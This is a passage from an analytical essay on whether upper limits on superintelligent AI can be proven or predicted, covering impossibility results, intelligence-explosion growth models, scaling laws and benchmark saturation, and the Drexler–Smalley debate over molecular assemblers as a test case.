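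### Limits that do decide cases

Proven limits do rule out some achievements. An ASI could not build a machine that runs forever and gives out more energy than it takes in. It also could not get a reply from a probe at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, in less than about eight and a half years, because light takes more than four years to travel each way.

Fox adds that no machine could compute a function that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not. The reasoning is that quantum mechanics seems to describe every physical process, a quantum computer could simulate any such process, and an ordinary computer could simulate the quantum computer, though perhaps far more slowly. The claim is a well-supported belief about physics rather than a theorem.

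Secret codes are one of the clearest cases. In a one-time pad, the sender shifts each letter of a message along the alphabet by a random number of places, returning to A after Z. The list of shifts is the key. It must be as long as the message, and the sender and receiver must keep it secret and never reuse it. The key 5, 17, 9 turns YES into DVB, and the key 16, 7, 5 turns NOW into DVB as well.

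Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the coded text of a properly used one-time pad reveals nothing about the message except its length, however much intelligence or computing power an eavesdropper has. If the message is three letters long, an eavesdropper who tries all 17,576 possible keys will get every three-letter combination exactly once, with no way to tell which was the message.

Most everyday encryption is weaker than a one-time pad, because it relies on calculations that are only thought to be hard. Basu and Sabin (2026) warn in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that if AI solves P versus NP, "everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets is at risk." The danger would arise only if P equals NP and the resulting method is fast in practice. Even then, a one-time pad would remain secure.

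But a spy can learn a secret without breaking the code that protects it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes how the US National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the post and planted hardware in them, stolen keys, and copied messages where they were unencrypted. An ASI could use similar methods, or persuade someone to reveal the message. Shannon's proof that the code cannot be broken therefore does not show that an ASI could not learn the secret.

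A perpetual motion machine is impossible even if it produces only slightly more energy than it uses, so there is no useful approximation to one. But people wanted such machines for cheap power, and a solar panel supplies power without breaking any law of physics. Proven limits are most restrictive for narrowly defined feats where a near miss is useless, and most of what people hope for from an ASI is much broader.

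### DeepMind's qualification

Genewein and colleagues ask whether an ASI's capabilities are fundamentally unpredictable and answer "Not quite". They explain that impossibility proofs hold exactly but may matter little in practice, so predictions may have to start from measurements of real systems, supported by theory.

They also say it would help to have theorems about problems that are hard to solve and have no good approximate solutions. *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets a higher standard for anyone who argues that computing resources limit what an AI can do. Such a person would have to show how well the AI's methods perform on a range of tasks, what extra resources it could obtain, and what economic, military or social results would follow. Nobody has done this for an ASI.

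AI systems might produce some of the missing theorems, since they have already produced several claimed limits on computation. People may have trouble checking these results as fast as they appear, because even after a computer has checked a proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic warned that no mathematician had yet checked its proof of VP ≠ VNP.

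Knowledge as of 2026 therefore gives good support to the premise that proven limits do not show whether most particular capabilities can be achieved. New theorems could settle some of these cases.

### From "not excluded" to "possible"

A feat may be impossible even if no known limit rules it out, so the absence of a known limit does not show that an ASI could achieve it. For about two thousand years, mathematicians looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. This was impossible all along, but nobody had proved it until Pierre Wantzel did in 1837.

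Inferring that something is possible because nobody has ruled it out can lead to a contradiction. Nobody has ruled out either a fast method for every problem in NP or a proof that no such method exists. If everything not ruled out were possible, an ASI could find both, but at most one can exist.

Fox points out that computer scientists have often claimed that no machine would ever do some task, such as inventing logical proofs or beating a top professional at Go, and machines later did it. These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust anyone who says "never" without a proof. But they do not show that machines will eventually do everything else, and the claims people remember are often the ones that turned out to be wrong. Genewein and colleagues stress that even AI far beyond the human level might not be able to cure ageing, upload human minds, or surround a star with solar collectors.

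To show that a feat is possible, we need positive evidence, such as a small version that works or something in nature that already does it. For example, trees take carbon dioxide out of the air every day. This proves that large-scale removal is possible, which we could not learn from the thermodynamic minimum alone, but it does not show that anyone could remove a trillion tonnes.

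## Whether trends or foresight can locate the ceiling

No theorem reveals a ceiling on an ASI's abilities, but measurements of existing AI might. A forecaster could plot AI's progress and estimate where the curve will flatten, or an expert could try to foresee what a far more capable mind would do. If either method worked, someone could fix the ceiling in advance.

### Why early growth hides the ceiling

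Many things grow quickly at first and slow down as they approach a limit, such as bacteria in a dish with a fixed supply of food. The logistic equation is the simplest description of such growth:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

Here A is the level of AI, K is the ceiling, and k is the relative growth rate when A is far below the ceiling. Dividing the equation by A gives the relative growth rate at any moment, k(1 − A/K).

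If A is 1 today, the growth rate is 0.99k with a ceiling of 100 and 0.9999k with a ceiling of 10,000. The second ceiling is a hundred times as high, but the growth rates differ by only about 1%. The table assumes that A would double every year without a ceiling.

| Years from now | A with a ceiling of 100 | A with a ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
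| 5 | 24 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 126 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 |

After a year of observations, a forecaster would have to tell 1.98 from 2.00. Measurements of AI progress are much too rough for that. For example, Genewein and colleagues report one estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result threefold each year, and another of sixfold.

If the forecaster could detect a 10% fall in the growth rate, she would get some warning of the ceiling when AI had reached a tenth of it, a little over three years before AI got halfway. But a temporary shortage of chips could cause the same fall, and she would also be assuming that the curve is logistic.

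World population shows how badly an early trend can mislead. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes a 1960 model that extended the accelerating growth of the time and predicted an infinite population in 2026. The actual figure is a little over 8 billion, and in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Demographers can forecast this because they have watched birth rates fall in one country after another, but nobody has a comparable record of advanced AI systems levelling off.

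### Ord's growth equation

AI progress could accelerate, as population growth once did, if AI helps to build better AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord starts from an equation that economists often use for this kind of feedback:

dA/dt = kA^r

If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year, and if r is 1, it grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite on a definite date. For example, with r = 2, k = 1 and a starting level of 1, A reaches 2 after half a year, 10 after 0.9 years and infinity after one year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. The infinity shows that the equation must stop describing reality before that date.

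In a version that Ord adapts from economics, r = 1 + λ − β. Here λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up research, and it is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. More efficient AI lets the same computers run more artificial researchers, so growth explodes if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.8, for example, growth explodes when β is 0.7 but is slower than exponential when β is 0.9.

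The evidence does not settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend the possibility in *Rebooting the singularity*. In an online discussion of a draft, a reader pointed out that the lower end of a 90% interval they had quoted for the returns to research should be 0.82, not 0.082. The corrected interval, 0.82 to 2.42, still allows either outcome, because an explosion requires a value above 1. Shah and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, though they think AI developers should prepare for an explosion. They cite a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after machines match people.

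A small difference in the returns could determine whether growth speeds up or slows down. In a model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each extra 1% of accumulated research raises the growth rate by 0.1% if returns are 1.1, and lowers it by 0.1% if they are 0.9.

AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider how easily more thinking can replace more computing. If it can do so easily, an explosion again requires λ to exceed β. If it can't, extra researchers end up waiting for computers, and an explosion requires each discovery to make the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one without AI. There is little sign of that in the history of the field.

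### How long each round of improvement takes

Self-improvement happens in steps, because a new AI cannot help with research until it is finished. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time. An AI may need only seconds to rewrite the program that organises its work, but training a new model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concentrates on software partly because a company can put improved software to work almost immediately.

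In an example that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, artificial researchers work on doubling the speed of computers, including their own. The first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Computers would therefore become infinitely fast after four years. But if no doubling could take less than three months, because factories need that long to make new chips, computers would be 32 times as fast after four years and would speed up sixteenfold every year after that.

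Ord proves that A becomes infinite by a definite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. A very small change in the generation times can decide whether this happens. If the nth step takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so A stays finite at every date however large the improvements are. If the nth step instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only about 2% less at the tenth step, the total time is finite, and A becomes infinite even if the improvements shrink in proportion to 1/n.

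Measuring the returns to AI research over a limited period cannot show whether growth will explode, because the outcome depends on returns at every later level of ability, which may be much stronger or much weaker. Suppose AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, ability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. This is finite at any time t, even though the first few months look like the start of an explosion. Ord still counts high measured returns as some evidence for an explosion and low returns as some evidence against one.

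### Six kinds of ceiling

The logistic equation is exponential growth with a braking term, −kA²/K, that is tiny at first. Ord points out that faster kinds of growth could have a brake too:

dA/dt = f(A) − g(A)

Here f is the growth we observe early on, and g is close to zero until A is large. Progress stops at the level of A where g equals f, but we can learn almost nothing about g from early measurements.

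Ord finds it plausible that AI will first improve exponentially at the speed of human research. Growth would then accelerate as AI takes over the work and the time between AI generations falls. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally level off. Someone who measured progress during the acceleration might predict that it would become infinite, and a little later they might predict endless steady growth.

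He lists six kinds of ceiling that could end the process, and they differ in what it would take to raise them. Intelligence has limits, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could lose a game with unfair rules. Resources impose a lower ceiling. If the most intelligent mind needs the energy of many of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, nobody will build it for a very long time.

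Particular technologies have ceilings as well. The best possible silicon chip may compute far less than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of whatever chips it runs on. The available training data may lack what a system needs to learn some skills, especially skills that people cannot put into words. The AI that starts the process may have flaws that end the process before it reaches any other ceiling.

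A flattening curve would not show which of the six caused it. If silicon were the cause, a new kind of chip might restart progress, so a forecaster who took the plateau to be the ceiling on ASI would be wrong.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad argues against the "singularity hypothesis", the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence could then grow so fast for so long. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

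His main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so, but the effort this took rose eighteenfold. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and thinks artificial researchers would have the same problem.

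Thorstad adds that a single slow step can delay the whole process, as slow-growing bacteria delay a search for antibiotics. Physical constraints also block some routes to improvement. The smallest transistors, for instance, are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

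For chess and Go, part of this argument depends on the scale used to measure performance, because a linear gain in Elo rating is an exponential gain in strength. That reply does not work for weather forecasting. In the discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a critic objected that ChatGPT does not get twice as good when it has twice as long to think. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson gave a different reply, that extra computing power can also run more artificial researchers, working on different problems at the same time.

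Genewein and colleagues give the best answer to the fishing argument. The effort required for chip research took more than forty years to grow 18-fold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months at the same cost. This assumes that the artificial researchers are as good as human ones, and having more of them would not make experiments run faster.

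Bostrom's own model of an explosion divides the effort that goes into improving an AI by the system's "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. He assumes that effort rises in proportion to intelligence. The result then depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | r in Ord's equation | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion | 2 | Infinite on a definite date |
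| Stays the same | 1 | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion | 0 | The same amount each year |

Bostrom supposes that computers have been doubling in ability every 18 months with roughly constant effort, and uses this to support the claim that recalcitrance falls. Thorstad (2022), an earlier version of his paper, replies that the effort was far from constant, as the record of chip research shows. *Don't Fear the Reaper* points out that Bostrom never considers rising recalcitrance, which would prevent an explosion.

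Thorstad makes a strong case that an explosion needs better evidence than its defenders have offered. But even rising recalcitrance does not give AI a ceiling, because something that rises by the same amount each year eventually passes every level. Even if growth is much slower, with r at −1 and each doubling taking four times as long as the one before, capability keeps doubling. Ord notes that diminishing returns alone can never halt progress in the standard economic models. A ceiling requires returns that shrink faster, as in Walsh's example, where each improvement is half the size of the last.

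Thorstad also has a good objection to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent machines. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person, helped to produce the computer. Thorstad replies that this shows the relationship at only one point, when the easy discoveries were still available. The same objection applies to anyone who concludes from a few years of slower progress that AI is near its ceiling.

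### DeepMind's seven bottlenecks

A forecaster could look for the obstacle that will slow progress, rather than extrapolate from past trends. Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks between AGI and ASI, and forces that might overcome each one.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow or stop progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new text | Simulations and AI-generated data |
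| Money and resources | Spending, chips or energy cannot keep growing | Income from AI and more efficient methods |
| Neural networks | Today's approach cannot reach AGI | New approaches, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Artificial researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI cannot form new concepts | Large groups of AIs, or learning from the world |
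| Evaluation problem | Nobody can test superhuman ability quickly enough | AI that writes and marks the tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to legal caps | Economic and military competition |

The shortage of data shows why it is hard to turn such a list into a forecast. By one estimate, developers will run out of high-quality text before the end of the decade. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse. But a model can use extra computing power to improve its answers and then learn from the improved versions, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing itself. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data may slow progress without blocking it.

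Most of the forces in the last column depend on AI itself. To calculate where a shortage of data would stop AI from improving, we would need to know how well AI could produce data by then, which is part of what we are trying to predict. A deliberate slowdown depends on politics instead. If a law capped AI tomorrow, we still wouldn't know what the technology could have done.

Genewein and colleagues do not predict which bottlenecks will matter. They think effective compute could grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, but that today's approach could also reach its natural limits by then.

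### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are the most precise trends in AI. They relate a language model's size, training data and computing power to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A simple version is

loss = E + c × C^(−a)

Here C is computing power, and c and a are constants that researchers fit to the data. E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove, since nobody can predict every word another person will write.

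In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, estimated that the exponent a was about 0.05. With that value, ten times as much computing power reduces the removable part of the loss by about 11%, and halving that part takes about a million times as much computing power. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the halving would take six years.

The formula includes a limit, E, on how well any model can predict text. A model that reached it would predict human writing as well as any system could, but we still would not know which diseases it could cure.

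Scaling laws can also fail. Genewein and colleagues say the laws have predicted performance very well over a limited range, but cite cases in which the simple formula does not hold. A law may also be based on the wrong mix of inputs, such as model size and training data. DeepMind's Chinchilla did better than larger models because its developers trained it on more data for its size. Developers now sometimes spend more computing power on later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks, than on the initial training that the original laws describe.

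A smooth fall in loss can also look like a sudden jump in ability. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% accuracy per step, it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% accuracy, it succeeds 90% of the time. Somebody who recorded only completed tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then rapid progress, though the model had been improving steadily.

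### FrontierMath and the end of a test

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best AI scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

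The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the original set had 50 problems and Epoch corrected many errors in between. Such errors can also cap scores regardless of ability. If a test's answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, even a perfect mathematician will score only about 90%.

A forecaster could fit a logistic curve to scores like these and find the test's ceiling of 100%. No score can be higher, so the scores had to level off whether or not AI's mathematical ability did. The next month, OpenAI and Anthropic announced their candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If these hold, AI's mathematical ability extended well beyond the test.

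Genewein and colleagues report that AI tests saturate faster and faster. Harder tests would let forecasters track progress for longer, but any test with a maximum score will eventually saturate too.

### Vinge's horizon and Vingean uncertainty

In *The coming technological singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that people would not be able to imagine what an ASI could do. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought our existing models of the world would then stop working, because minds greater than ours would be driving events.

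The thirty years he forecast ended in 2023 without any system that meets DeepMind's bar for ASI, though elsewhere in the essay he allowed until 2030. His claim that we cannot fully predict a greater mind does not depend on the date, because if we could work out everything such a mind would think of, we could have thought of it ourselves.

Yudkowsky used the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the kind of uncertainty we have about an agent more capable than we are. We may be unable to predict its actions but still be confident about the result. If someone playing a chess program has a 50% chance of guessing each of its moves, her chance of guessing all 40 of its moves in a game is about one in a trillion. Yet she can be almost certain that the program will beat her, and she becomes more confident of this as she learns how strong it is.

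A spectator can safely predict that a chess program will beat a human without knowing how, because she knows the program's goal, she has a record of its earlier games, and the human will make mistakes that it can use. Similar predictions about what an ASI could achieve are less safe. It might not be able to cure a particular disease, for example, because a cure may not exist. Nor could a superintelligence beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because careful play always secures at least a draw.

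Vingean reasoning therefore supports predictions that an ASI would do better than people where improvement is possible, but it does not show how much improvement is possible.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy tries to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its goals. He reasons that a person who could predict all of the system's decisions could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is more intelligent than any person.

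The argument is plausible for a person who has only her own mind to work with. It is less convincing as a general proof, because predicting a decision is not always as hard as making it. A patient may know that her doctor always prescribes penicillin for a certain infection without knowing why it works. Someone with a copy of an AI's program could also predict the AI's decisions by running the copy first, without being as intelligent as the AI.

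Even if the proof succeeds, it concerns a system's choices, not the most it could achieve. People who cannot predict each move of a chess program still know that it will never win more than 100% of its games. Yampolskiy also does not think that improvement must continue indefinitely. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), his reply to Walsh, he repeats his earlier statement that the law of diminishing returns "quickly sets in", and that later improvements are likely to be rarer and less significant.

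### Bounding outcomes without foreseeing methods

We can sometimes put a limit on a result without knowing how anyone would try to achieve it. A chess player with only a king left cannot checkmate, whichever moves she chooses and however intelligent she is, because a lone king can never give check. Similarly, we don't have to foresee an ASI's plans to know that it could not get a reply from Proxima Centauri within a year.

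Setting an upper limit on an AI's capabilities requires a claim about every possible method, and such claims are easy to get wrong. For example, if a plan to find an antibiotic requires five successive experiments that take 50 days in total, those 50 days limit only that plan, because an AI might invent a faster test or need fewer experiments.

A forecaster can make the bound more general by assuming less about the method. For example, any treatment for an infection must affect the infected person, but this rules out very little. If she assumes that the treatment must be a drug, she can say more about how long it will take to develop, but the ASI might use something else. She would need to find a step that every method must include, and show how much that step restricts the result, to get a useful bound on a particular feat.

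## Molecular nanotechnology as a test of the argument

Building machines atom by atom is a good test of whether anyone can show that a feat is impossible even for an ASI. Scientists have argued about its limits since the 1980s, mostly without mentioning AI, but they have not shown that every method needs some step that cannot work. If they had, we would know that an ASI could not do it either.

### What Drexler proposed

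Ordinary factories handle atoms in bulk, and even a chip maker etches billions of them at a time. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed handling molecules one by one. In *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981), he argued that once biochemists could design proteins, they could build molecular machinery to position reactive molecules with atomic precision. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, later reissued in a new edition as *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023), made the idea famous. In 1992 he set out the engineering in *Nanosystems*.

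The basic device, an assembler, is a tiny robot arm controlled by a computer. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes one that would be 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) long and contain a few million atoms. In a process called mechanosynthesis, the arm would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot, wait for a bond to form, and pull away, leaving a few atoms behind. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid collide at random, and the chemist has little control over where they join.

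A single arm would be too slow to build anything large. According to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, an arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make a gram of product. Drexler therefore proposed a "nanofactory", in which huge numbers of arms make small parts and larger machines join them. If each stage joined a thousand pieces into one, ten stages could combine 1,000^10 = 10^30 molecules, more than a car contains. A factory that could make all its own parts could also build a copy of itself, even if no single machine inside it could copy itself.

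The nanotechnology in shops is much less ambitious. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, mentions stain-resistant trousers, sun creams and reinforced tennis rackets in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004). Most definitions of nanotechnology cover any control of matter on scales of 1 to 100 nanometres. Manufacturers don't make these products by placing molecules one at a time, so the products are not evidence that assemblers would work.

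### The evidence from living cells

Drexler's best argument is that cells already contain programmable molecular machines. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order they specify. Cells also copy themselves, and a bacterium such as *E. coli* can do so in about 20 minutes.

Drexler admits that proteins are poor building materials, because they stop working when they dry out and cook when they get hot. But people built steel machines with their hands, and he thinks engineers could likewise use protein machines to build tougher ones. For example, an enzyme-like machine might add carbon atoms to a small spot, layer by layer, until they formed a diamond fibre.

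Cells prove that programmable, self-copying molecular machines are possible, but not that diamond ones are. A ribosome makes only one kind of chain and works in water, and nature contains no diamond machine that builds others. Jones draws the opposite lesson from biology. He expects its soft, flexible machines to be hard to beat because they have adapted to the physics of very small things over billions of years of evolution.

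### A kilogram in an hour

*Nanosystems* gives unusually specific performance figures, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy lists in a review of the subject. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and a system could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes one of Drexler's designs as taking about an hour.

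The speed comes mostly from the small size. If an arm is a millionth as long but its tip moves at the same speed, each stroke takes a millionth of the time.

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. An arm that places a million atoms a second places 3.6 × 10^9 in an hour, so making the object in an hour takes about

5 × 10^25 / (3.6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.4 × 10^16 arms

Freitas and Merkle say that thousands of arms could fit in a cubic micrometre. At a thousand per cubic micrometre, all the arms would take up about 14 cubic centimetres, roughly a tablespoon. The assumed speed is therefore consistent with a desktop factory, but the calculation does not show that any arm could work that fast.

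Drexler made a similar estimate in 1986 for a machine that copies itself. He added up the parts, got fewer than 150 million atoms, and assumed a billion to be safe. Freitas and Merkle quote him as calculating that the machine, working at a million atoms a second, would copy itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, one machine would become a kilogram of machines after 56 doublings, in under 16 hours. This assumes that the machines never run out of power or raw materials and that the copies work.

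An assembler's copies work only if errors in building them are very rare. Drexler's smallest proposed assembler has about 20 million atoms, and according to Freitas and Merkle it could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. If each operation places one atom, a copy would then contain 0.2 errors on average, and about 82% of copies would be perfect. At one error in a million operations, a copy would contain 20 errors on average, and only about one copy in 500 million would be perfect. Drexler expected mature systems to achieve one error in 10^15 operations.

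### Smalley's fingers

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such assemblers were impossible. To control a reaction, he reasoned, an arm would need a separate finger for every atom involved. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might stay attached. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes him as saying that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers".

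*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) prints four letters in which the two men debated this. Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. An arm would hold a whole molecule, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours. He added that enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without gripping each atom.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he argued that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Its conveyors and arms would bring molecules together without a liquid and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules away. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could choose different molecules or make something else.

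In his last letter, Smalley compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He argued that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He thought the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

The objection about fingers does not refute what Drexler proposed. The claim about water is also weak, because some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water, and chip makers grow silicon crystals without water. In June 2004 Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse it, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004).

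The short list is a much better objection. A nanofactory that copies itself needs enough reliable reactions to make all of its parts, and we cannot tell how many exist without experiments or very accurate simulations. Neither man had experimental results that settled this. None of the experts Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology is feasible.

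### Jones on heat and surfaces

Jones does not think Drexler's approach breaks any physical law, but he considers it the least likely way to build advanced molecular machines. One of his main reasons is heat. Atoms at room temperature never stop moving, so the tip of an arm wanders around its target by a typical distance of

σ = √(kT / s)

Here s is the stiffness of the arm in newtons per metre, and kT is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, as in Landauer's limit. Suppose the arm misplaces an atom whenever its tip is more than 0.1 nanometres (roughly half an atom's width) off target in one direction. The table shows the results at 300 K.

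| Stiffness (N/m) | Typical wobble (nm) | Chance of misplacing an atom | Chance that a 20-million-atom assembler is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.029 | 1 in 2,000 | Practically zero |
| 10 | 0.020 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 60 million |
| 20 | 0.014 | 1 in 275 billion | 99.99% |

Doubling the stiffness from 10 to 20 turns an almost hopeless machine into an almost perfect one.

In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, Jones accepts Drexler's calculation that the tip of a stiff enough arm would wander by less than an atom's width. But he objects that the arm's supports and all the other moving parts would wobble too. Simulations usually hold some points fixed, which no real machine could do. The table shows how much the error rate could rise if the supports made the arm half as stiff as its designers expected.

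Surfaces also cause trouble, because small parts have a larger share of their atoms on the surface. These atoms may rearrange themselves, and some tiny diamond clusters form a graphite-like outer layer. Parts may also stick together or heat up as they rub. The friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low in the cases where Jones could compare them with detailed simulations. The machinery would also have to take in raw materials while keeping out stray water and oxygen, which could ruin it.

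Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, reply that such problems are "research challenges, not showstoppers". They say that a suitable chemical coating keeps most diamond particles from turning to graphite, and that experiments have found surfaces that slide over each other with very little friction. But they do not claim to have solved everything, and the Nanofactory Collaboration, which promotes this approach, describes its own long list of technical challenges as "almost certainly incomplete".

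The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. In the comments on his blog, Jones said that if he were refereeing a $50 million proposal to develop the technology, he would reject it but recommend $2 million for preliminary studies. This implies that he did not think the technology was provably impossible.

### The National Research Council's review

The US Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to determine whether self-assembling molecules could be used in manufacturing. In *A Matter of Size* (National Research Council, 2006), its committee concluded that these molecules could already produce materials and fairly simple devices. But simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so almost every copy of a sufficiently complicated product will have a fault.

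The committee also examined Drexler's proposed machines, which would have to combine a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. His calculations used accepted science, but many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

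It added that one could calculate how complex and perfect the products might be, but not predict this with confidence. The table of arm stiffness shows how both can be true. The formula is reliable, but a twofold error in one input can change the answer from success to failure.

The committee officially found that the technology's upper limit was unknown, and it did so without considering ASI. This supports the view that nobody can state the limit in advance, at least for this technology in 2006. But the committee attributed the uncertainty mainly to a lack of experiments, and two years later Freitas and Merkle complained that diamond machinery had received "zero years" of intense research. The limit may therefore have been unknown partly because few people had looked for it.

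The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and to more recent studies of space elevators, cables that would carry loads into orbit. A rocket launched the first satellite 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's study, but nobody has built a space elevator.

### Molecular machines in 2026

Since the review, researchers have made far more progress with soft machines than with hard ones. When Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation*, biochemists could not predict how a long protein would fold, and he warned that false starts might take up many lifetimes. AlphaFold has since solved much of that problem, and other programs design new proteins. In 2023 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported that 19% of the proteins it had designed to stick to chosen targets did so, about a hundred times the success rate of earlier methods. In 2025 the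 laboratory described efficient enzymes it had designed from scratch.

DNA is also a useful building material, because strands with matching sequences stick together. Researchers routinely fold DNA into shapes about 100 nanometres across. In 2022 a German-led team described a DNA motor that an alternating electric field can turn at up to 250 revolutions a minute, about four a second. Drexler estimated that some mechanical parts could move about a billion times a second.

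Chemists have also built a simple artificial version of the ribosome. In 2013 a team led by David Leigh at the University of Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a track, picks up three amino acids and joins them in order. It took about 12 hours to add each amino acid, while a bacterial ribosome adds 15 or more a second.

Placing single atoms is more precise but slow. In 2008 researchers in Japan used the tip of a microscope to swap atoms on a surface at room temperature, and wrote "Si", the symbol for silicon, with 12 atoms in an hour and a half. At that rate, placing the 20 million atoms of Drexler's smallest assembler would take almost 300 years. In 2016 a Dutch team arranged chlorine atoms into a memory of about 8,000 bits, though it had to keep the memory very cold.

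The most useful application so far may be in quantum computing. In December 2025 an Australian team described a processor with 11 quantum bits, based on nine phosphorus atoms in a silicon crystal. The team positioned the atoms by using a microscope tip to remove selected hydrogen atoms from the surface, a technique the National Research Council had described in 2006. Such devices show that placing atoms precisely can be valuable even when it is slow. But no laboratory has built a machine with moving parts by placing its atoms one at a time, let alone one that makes other machines.

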